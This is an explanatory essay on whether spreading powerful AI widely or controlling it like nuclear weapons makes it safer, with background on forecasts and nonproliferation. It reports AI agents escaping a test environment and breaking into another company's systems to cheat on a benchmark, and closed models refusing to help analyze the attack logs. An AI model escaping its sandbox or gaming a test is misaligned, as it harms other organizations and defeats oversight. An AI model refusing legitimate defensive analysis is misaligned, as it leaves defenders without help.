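# Many competing AI systems or nuclear-style control: which makes AI easier to govern

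## The dispute: spread powerful AI widely or hold it tightly

People who want powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe disagree about how many organizations should be able to build it. Some argue that if many developers build their own systems, no single company or state will control them all, and each system can catch or counter what another does. Others argue that AI that could kill on the scale of nuclear weapons needs similar handling. Few states have nuclear weapons, and governments keep them scarce by controlling the materials and sending inspectors. The news outlet Axios, in *AI's manifesto war*, reduced the dispute to whether safety comes from "spreading powerful AI or containing it". The argument goes back at least to 2015. In July 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies took it to Washington, with rival proposals released within two weeks of one another.

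An AI model of the kind at issue consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model and can also alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Both training and running a model take computing power, or compute. A developer is an organization that trains its own models, as opposed to one that only uses them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label keeps moving. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have a standards body draw the line with a set of benchmark tests and redraw it regularly. (Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.)

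With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's service and have no access to the weights. The developer can watch for abuse and can change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them afterward. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from companies defending such models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Releasing the weights is also not enough to make a model open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

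The dangers are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with the help of AI, such as a cyberattack or an engineered virus. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and nobody can readily stop it. Open weights bear most directly on misuse, because they let anyone use the model. A limited case of unintended aims, which both sides of the dispute can cite, came in July 2026. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a flaw unknown to the software's makers and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI had kept the models' weights in-house, but that did not prevent the attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds,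 so the company used open models that it could run itself.

### Many developers, many users, open weights

"Spreading AI" can mean more developers, more users or published model weights. Each can happen without the others, but people on both sides of the dispute switch between these meanings without saying so.

One company could serve billions of people from a single closed model and still be able to alter it or cut it off for all of them at once. A dozen companies could each train a frontier model and sell access to it without releasing the weights for outsiders to download. Or one developer could publish one model, and thousands of organizations could adapt it to their own needs. The resulting systems would have many independent owners, but they would all be based on the same model and may well share its flaws.

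In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg mainly argues for many users, each with a personal AI agent. He adds that several frontier labs with different values would strengthen the balance, and he supports open models as a separate matter. These goals call for different policies. For example, a government could ban publishing weights without changing the number of developers, or subsidize new developers without any weights being published.

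In late 2026, some leading AI models are open and others are closed. Mozilla reports that on September 1 the four highest-ranked models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open, and that open models trailed closed ones by about four months on average. Some companies release both kinds. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October and published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open, three days later.

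### The argument of 2015

OpenAI began as an attempt to spread AI widely. It was announced on December 11, 2015 as a nonprofit with a billion dollars in pledges that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). Its researchers would publish their papers and code and share any patents. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their thinking to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said there were two schools of thought, many AIs or a small number, and "we think probably many is good". Levy asked whether that would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He worried about a single, vastly more powerful AI with nothing to counteract it. This is an early form of the balance-of-power argument, the claim that widely spread, competing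 AI systems keep one another and their owners in check. Altman's answers also did not distinguish between having many AIs, giving everyone access to AI, and making AI open source.

Scott Alexander replied six days after the founding, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a group of elites in 1920 who fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car, and they send the instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere.

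The parable rests on Alexander's argument that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" determine the speed of everyone's research. If a careful team publishes its design for a very capable AI but waits to build it until it has tested the design, a careless rival can download the work, skip the tests and finish first. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan is reasonable if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it, because the main worry is then who owns it. But if AI leaps from the level of a cow to far beyond human within weeks, or if its makers cannot correct it, giving everyone a copy would not protect anyone.

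Eleven years later, the condition about speed is closer to being met than the one about control. Progress has been fast, but gradual enough that several developers have stayed within months of each other, which is closer to Alexander's slow case. That may not last, since many employees of the leading labs now expect AI to take over AI research and progress to accelerate sharply afterward. The Hugging Face break-in is a small instance of the control problem that he accused the founders of skipping.

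The nuclear comparison is also narrower than it looks. The danger in Alexander's story is a weapon that destroys its own builder by accident, which makes the essay a strong argument about loss of control but a much weaker one about proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors who each keep command of it. Alexander himself observed that the real American monopoly on the bomb ended, that states from Israel to North Korea acquired it, and that "things are pretty okay".

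The essay reached the founders within weeks. In an email published by the site Internal Tech Emails, Hassabis pointed Musk to it and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but that OpenAI need not share the science. Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI, which published the exchange during a later dispute with him and had good reason to pick that line. By January 2016, then, Sutskever wanted many people to use OpenAI's AI but planned for the company to eventually stop sharing the research behind it.

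### The documents of 2026

By mid-July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said in writing that frontier AI needs regulation soon, and Washington had twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to frontier models, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Then came the Hugging Face break-in and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the frontier. Reports followed that some US officials were considering limits on Chinese models. The documents appeared in this order:

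- July 14: Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight to test frontier models before release, voluntarily at first and whether open or closed.
- July 24: 25 companies and organizations, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among them, urged policymakers in "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" not to restrict open-weight models prematurely.
- July 27: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied ever having sought a ban on open weights and asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, along with measures to slow China's developers.
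- July 28: 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government, in "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.
- July 28: Zuckerberg (2026), in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, told readers of the Wall Street Journal that the question was who would have access to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
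- August 10: Zuckerberg expanded the article into the essay on Meta's site, in which "balance of power" appears 23 times by the count of the trade publication PPC Land.
- September 3: the sponsors of state AI safety laws, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), called the reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot".
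- September 15: Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a general slowdown, and that Chinese authorities, the US president and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dismissed such fears.

Support for the July 24 letter grew quickly. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the first day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put the number at 235 by August 2. Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) lists about 270, now including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

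The employees' petition had 1,324 names by August 2. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists senior signatories including OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei. Mowshowitz also reproduces a tally from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The petitioners asked for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the request as conditional.

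The July documents conflict less than the headlines suggested. OpenAI signed the letter for open weights and endorsed the petition for a brake, and the two positions are consistent. Meta's chief scientist signed the petition. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make protections easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Nobody in the July exchange asked for AI to be controlled as nuclear weapons are. The closest proposals were Amodei's limits on chip sales, which resemble controls on nuclear materials, and Hassabis's tests, which somewhat resemble inspections.

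Critics outside the companies disagreed more sharply. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had reduced AI safety to who holds power, when the recent incidents raised the question of whether anyone can control the systems at all. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that governments should bring about a pause in advanced AI development. In his view, neither many developers nor a few should be building such systems yet.

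### Who gains from which answer

Every company in this dispute stands to earn money from the policy it recommends. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so each new developer is a possible customer. Axios wrote that for hardware sellers, "the more models the merrier". Microsoft and Amazon rent out compute and can earn from open models that run in their data centers. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that only they hold. Free models of nearly the same quality limit what they can charge, so rules that restricted those models would help them, at a time when both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Axios also noted that restrictions could hurt the same companies by raising the cost of AI and limiting its adoption.

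PPC Land pointed out that advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, pays for Meta's compute. The August essay never mentions this. Patience wrote that Meta has no cloud business through which to sell its models and makes no money directly from either of its October releases. Meta therefore loses little by giving a model away, and its rivals lose more. Google could afford Hassabis's testing regime more easily than a newcomer to the frontier. The petition also has a commercial side, because a slowdown that binds every developer hurts an employer less than one it undertakes alone.

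The positions only roughly match these interests. Google and OpenAI signed a letter that conflicts with their main AI business. Amodei, accused of wanting a ban to protect Anthropic's sales, answered that the tests he asks for would apply to closed models too, including Anthropic's. A chip seller may be right about open models whatever its motive.

### What the answer depends on

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. One question is how much damage a single frontier model could do, compared with a nuclear weapon, if it were in the wrong hands or under nobody's control. If it could do far less, strict control may do more harm than it prevents. Another question is whether strict control is possible. Bombs need scarce physical material, whereas model weights are a file that anyone can copy, and a four-month lead leaves little time to benefit from a restriction.

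The two sides also guess differently about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has the same model, and each could be right about the field it has in mind. The letter's signatories are thinking of software, where defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. Amodei fears that in biology, a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly while the defense takes years.

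Altman's answer to Levy assumed that many AIs would work against the occasional bad one. To do so, they must detect it, be able to stop it, and not have gone wrong in the same way at the same time. More developers may also mean a faster race, with less testing and more parties for any rule to bind. But if there are fewer, fewer outsiders can spot a failure, and the remaining developers hold more power.

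## Is the most capable AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons?

In 2014 Elon Musk posted that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He referred back to the post in September 2026, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about their own products, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). On September 15 Bernie Sanders, a US senator from Vermont, said the potential danger of AI was "probably greater" than that of nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons* (2026). By December 2 he had called AI a "national emergency". His bill would ban the development of superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until new protections are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

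In *Sam Altman says trust me*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Sanders the next day. He objected that estimates of nuclear deaths rest on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, weapons tests and rough knowledge of how many warheads exist, whereas the claims about AI were "mere speculation". He also argued that a nuclear war would kill far more people. Standard estimates for such a war run to hundreds of millions of deaths, while Covid-19 killed 19 to 36 million people, counting unexplained deaths. Even if misuse of AI caused something as bad as Covid-19, the toll would be an order of magnitude lower than that of a nuclear war. He thought most of the world would support closing data centers, or even bombing them, long before the harm from AI got worse than that.

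Marcus is right that the evidence is uneven, but he compares only death tolls and ignores how likely each disaster is, which Sanders may well have been including in "danger". Marcus himself also chose Covid as the upper limit, and bombing a data center would not stop a virus that was already spreading. He doubts that AI will ever attack humans on its own. It has not, although in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers without anyone telling them to.

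Other people compare AI to nuclear weapons without saying which is more dangerous. At Davos in January, Amodei compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). That comparison is about who should have an input to AI, and it could be apt even if AI were less dangerous than nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who helped invent the neural networks behind today's AI, told the news agency AFP that controlling AI is an international challenge, as nuclear weapons are. Digi.no reported this under the headline *KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* ("AI is like nuclear weapons", 2026), which is a much stronger claim than he made.

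### The parts of "more dangerous"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "dangerous" for several different quantities. Whether AI or nuclear weapons rank higher depends on which quantity is meant.

| | Nuclear weapons | The most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | Tens of millions dead within hours, perhaps billions later from famine | Anything from a severe epidemic to human extinction, with no precedent to measure from |
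| Chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 (2022 forecasts) | 4% to 8% | 2% to 12% |
| Who could cause it | The leaders of nine states | Developers, people who hold the weights, and users who get past a model's protections |
| Acting on its own | No, though a false alarm can mislead the people in charge | Yes, so far in attacks on computers |
| Warning | Minutes once missiles are in the air, but nobody can miss the attack | Possibly months of visible progress, then an attack that may go unnoticed at first |
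| Reversibility | Governments can dismantle warheads but cannot undo a war | A developer can withdraw a closed model but not weights it has released |
| Benefits lost by restricting it | Deterrence, for the states that rely on it | Uses in medicine, science, business and defense |

The last row matters more than the public debate suggests. A government that restricts a frontier model loses the benefits people would have gained from using it, such as new medicine or software, while giving up a warhead involves no such loss.

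### Deaths in a nuclear war

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles. Of those, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated page, breaks down the same total by country. Russia has 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. These figures are uncertain because most of these governments publish almost nothing about their arsenals. The world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the decline came in the 1990s. The total is still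 falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and the number available for use is rising again.

*Plan A*, a simulation by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS), is often cited for the immediate deaths in a nuclear war. It models a war between the United States and Russia that escalates from battlefield strikes to attacks on each side's forces and then on cities. In the simulation, more than 90 million people are killed or injured within the first few hours. The Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario* breaks this down into 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured.

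The researchers got these numbers by assigning weapons to targets and running each strike through NUKEMAP, an online tool that estimates casualties, according to the Arms Control Association. They did not count deaths from fallout, the collapse of medical care or a change in the climate, which is one reason their toll is far below the hundreds of millions that Marcus cites from formerly secret US government estimates.

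Nuclear winter could kill far more people than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, and crops would fail across much of the world. The review *Extinction of the human species* describes a dispute between two groups of modelers. Xia and colleagues estimate over 5 billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, and over 2 billion from one between India and Pakistan. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder outcome. According to the review, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

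In 2021, the US Congress asked for a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found the greatest uncertainty near the start of the causal chain, in how much burns and how much smoke results, and near its end, in how ecosystems and societies respond. The uncertainty also accumulates from each step to the next. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided after the report appeared.

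Published estimates of deaths in a US–Russian nuclear war range from 34 million to more than 5 billion, a factor of about 150. Marcus's point about evidence holds for blast deaths, but the estimates of famine deaths, which make up most of the worst case, also come from models that nobody has been able to test.

### How AI could kill on that scale

When Axios asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, almost all named a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. In the scenario they fear, someone uses a capable model to look for genetic changes that would make a known pathogen more transmissible, harder to detect or resistant to treatment. The attacker then makes the changes with gene-editing tools, which are getting cheaper. By the time health authorities recognize the disease, it has spread too far to contain easily.

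Axios calls this plausible but not likely. Engineering a new pathogen today takes rare expertise, specialized equipment and years of failed experiments. A model can supply much of the expertise and may reduce the failures, but the attacker still needs a laboratory. Far fewer people could therefore carry out such an attack than can download a model, but they could still far outnumber the people who can launch a nuclear missile, which requires a state's arsenal.

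The other route is loss of control. In ABC News's description, AI gets steadily better at improving itself until people can no longer oversee it, then takes over vital infrastructure and kills millions of people, or everyone. The analysts ABC interviewed disagreed about this scenario. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, took it seriously but saw "a lot of uncertainty" about whether the feedback loop is feasible. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought it received more media attention than its likelihood justified.

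The senior researchers whom Digi.no quotes are split in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2040 did not seem unreasonable, though such a figure is very hard to calculate. The linguist Emily Bender said the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of baseless claims that distract from harm the companies already do.

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares the danger of AI to a nuclear winter rather than to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It argues that AI disrupts systems that societies depend on, and that the damage spreads in complex and uncertain ways. It was a response to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 in which hundreds of AI figures listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Treating AI as an all-or-nothing threat,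 the essay argues, could revive the thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

The comparison with nuclear winter also suits the pathogen scenario. In both, the death toll depends on a chain of steps, several of which involve how people respond, and a small error early on can become a large one by the end. The essay's own examples of disinformation, polarization and fake media have aged less well. These are slow social harms, whereas an AI system that breaks into another company's computers is closer to a sudden attack, even if the damage so far has been small.

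### What forecasters expected in 2022

The best-known attempt to compare the risks of AI and nuclear weapons is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward its accuracy, so for long-range questions the organizers paid participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts.

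The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years) by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). For AI, the group's medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, as Hadshar reported in a summary written with the institute. Superforecasters therefore thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone.

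Domain experts gave higher risk estimates for AI than for nuclear weapons. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction, while nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 8% and 0.55%. But the estimates came from different people, about 30 AI experts and only 13 nuclear experts, each rating their own subject. People who choose to study a danger may worry about it more than others do.

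Nuclear weapons have a longer record than AI, but forecasters still disagreed about how to use it to estimate the probability of a nuclear catastrophe. Some set the base rate at zero because the bombs of 1945 killed far less than a tenth of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, or tried to estimate how close each Cold War near miss had come to war. One team found that the choice of method could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

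Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Readers of the announcement raised two further problems. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. Trained forecasters are presumably affected less by the wording, but nobody had tested how much less.

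The tournament is now mainly of historical interest because its participants badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 38 questions that had resolved. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and views about long-run danger, so the short-run results don't show that the experts were right about the risk. The superforecasters' low estimates for AI depended partly on expecting slow progress. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, they raised their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to fully replace human labor arrives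 by 2070.

### Multiplying probability by deaths

Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The lowest toll that counts as a catastrophe is roughly a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. If every catastrophe killed that many, the superforecasters' 4% probability for nuclear weapons would mean 32 million expected deaths by 2100, and their 2.13% for AI would mean 17 million. The domain experts' probabilities reverse the ranking, with 64 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 96 million from AI.

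That calculation treats extinction as if it killed only 800 million people. A better one separates it from lesser catastrophes. If *c* is the probability of catastrophe and *x* the probability of extinction, expected deaths are

(*c* − *x*) × 800 million + *x* × 8 billion.

For the superforecasters on AI, this is 1.75% of 800 million plus 0.38% of 8 billion, or 14 million plus 30 million.

| Forecasters | Threat | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths, simple | Expected deaths, extinction separate |
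|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 32 million | 37 million |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 17 million | 44 million |
| Domain experts | Nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.55% | 64 million | 104 million |
| Domain experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 96 million | 312 million |

AI now ranks first in both groups, but only narrowly among the superforecasters. With their probabilities, nuclear weapons would rank first again if nuclear catastrophes short of extinction killed more than about 980 million people on average, instead of 800 million. With the experts' probabilities, the average would have to exceed about 3.6 billion. The toll of 5 billion from Xia and colleagues would put nuclear weapons first in both groups if every such catastrophe killed that many people and the toll of AI catastrophes short of extinction stayed at the minimum. So the ranking depends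 partly on how much soot burning cities produce.

Subtracting one median from another gives only an approximation, and the two dangers overlap because some forecasters imagined AI killing people with nuclear weapons. The calculation also counts only people alive at the time. Including the future generations that extinction would prevent would give extinction far more weight, which favors ranking AI first.

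### The 2026 panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, provides newer estimates. In late 2025, the researchers surveyed 272 specialists, from 37 countries according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. For 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030.

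On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, and from AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%, if governments and companies added no new measures. Both estimates fell to 12% if they instead made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The survey did not define those efforts, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

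The 21.5% is not comparable with the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. They also counted financial damage of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, and intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy.

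The panel also did not rate nuclear war as a separate danger, so its answers cannot be used to rank AI against nuclear war. The 24 probabilities cannot be added together either, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under both of the leading risks. The answers are still evidence that a large group of specialists sees a serious chance of great harm from AI within five years, and thinks ordinary precautions could remove almost half of that chance for the two leading risks.

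### What a danger rating can and cannot decide

Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons a year before he backed spreading it widely through OpenAI. Sanders rates the danger similarly but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Marcus thinks AI is much less dangerous than nuclear war but still wants federal regulation, though he calls Sanders's proposal overbearing.

These positions are consistent because a control regime's value depends on how much of the danger it removes. Suppose strict limits on who may build AI would prevent only 5% of the expected deaths, because people would evade them, while mandatory testing would prevent 20%. Testing would then save more lives whether expected deaths were 44 million or 312 million. If the percentages were reversed, strict limits would save more in both cases. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good estimates. A higher expected death toll does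 justify spending more and giving up more benefits for a measure that works, but it doesn't make an ineffective measure work.

Hadshar makes a similar point about spending. The size of a risk shouldn't affect what people do if nothing can reduce it, and extra work on a small risk may still be worthwhile if few people are working on it. The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned this way. Hadshar and the institute's researchers found that the superforecasters would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 divided among the threats, although they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely. In the survey after the tournament, they gave nuclear weapons more than AI only when they imagined spending $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing.

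Whether keeping AI in few hands makes it safer also depends on the source of the danger. Restricting AI leaves fewer possible attackers, but it reduces the risk of losing control of AI only if the remaining developers are careful, and it makes domination by a few people more likely.

Saeri and colleagues' panel rated racing and concentrated power as about equally dangerous. With no new measures, it gave a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competition between developers or states, and an 18.0% chance from the concentration of power and wealth. With pragmatic measures, its estimates fell to 7% for competition but only to 11% for concentrated power. One expert called concentrated power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organizations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

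## How nuclear weapons are kept to a few states

Governments failed to keep the design of the nuclear bomb secret, and countries as poor as North Korea and Pakistan have built one. A bomb's explosive must be highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce because only large, expensive plants can produce them in quantity. This fissile material is a chokepoint, an input so scarce and necessary, and made by so few suppliers, that controlling it controls the product. Much of nonproliferation, the effort to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, is watching this material and the equipment that makes it, and the rest is giving governments reasons not to want a bomb.

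### Making the material

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by only about 1%, so a modern plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share slightly, so the gas has to pass through many.

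Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If *F* kilograms of feed become *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of waste, and *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each, the work is

*W* = *P*·*V*(*x*<sub>P</sub>) + *T*·*V*(*x*<sub>T</sub>) − *F*·*V*(*x*<sub>F</sub>), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

One bomb requires roughly 27 kg of uranium enriched to 93%. Producing that much takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 units of enrichment work, if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each do about 0.8 units a year, so 5,000 of them would take about 16 months. Most of that time is spent on the early stages, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove.

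| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time left for 5,000 such centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 0% | 16 months |
| Power-plant fuel (4%) | 66% | 5 to 6 months |
| 20% enriched | 90% | 7 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 97% | 2 weeks |

A country that makes its own reactor fuel has therefore done two-thirds of the work for a bomb without breaking any rule.

Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a running reactor. Extracting it from the spent fuel is called reprocessing, and the fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely from behind thick shielding. Reactors give off heat that satellites can see, and reprocessing releases a telltale gas, krypton-85. Uranium-enrichment centrifuges are much easier to hide because they need little power and fit in a tunnel. Iran secretly built enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and outsiders exposed them only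 in 2002 and 2009, respectively.

### The plan of 1946

The first proposal for controlling atomic energy was more ambitious than anything governments later adopted. In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that inspections would not be enough if every country ran its own plants, because many of the steps toward a power station are also steps toward a bomb. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

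Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as a delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterward. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

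Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviets would have opened their mines and laboratories while only the Americans had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed without verification, meaning a way to check that the other side was keeping the agreement without relying on its word. Better drafting would probably not have helped. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, quotes Gromyko's later recollection that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb and understood that Truman would not give up the American ones. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in August 1949, although an American intelligence report from earlier that year had named mid-1953 as the most likely date.

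### The bargain of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated a weaker arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections, and in return they got access to civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear states also promised to negotiate "in good faith" toward disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

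The treaty now has 191 members by the usual count, which includes North Korea although it announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Members may run their own enrichment and reprocessing plants if they declare them, the arrangement Oppenheimer's group had warned against. Robichaud writes that a state can meet all its obligations and still be "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

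### Counting the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, does the checking. Its safeguards are the accounting and inspections meant to reveal whether a state has diverted material to weapons. At each plant, inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and work out

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

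The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely exactly zero, because some material sticks in pipes and every measurement has an error. Between inspectors' visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything.

To decide how large a gap is serious, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, distinguishes this from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction, since the agency's figure also allows for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives these values, along with the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts:

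| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested every other part of the bomb. They help the agency decide how often to inspect.

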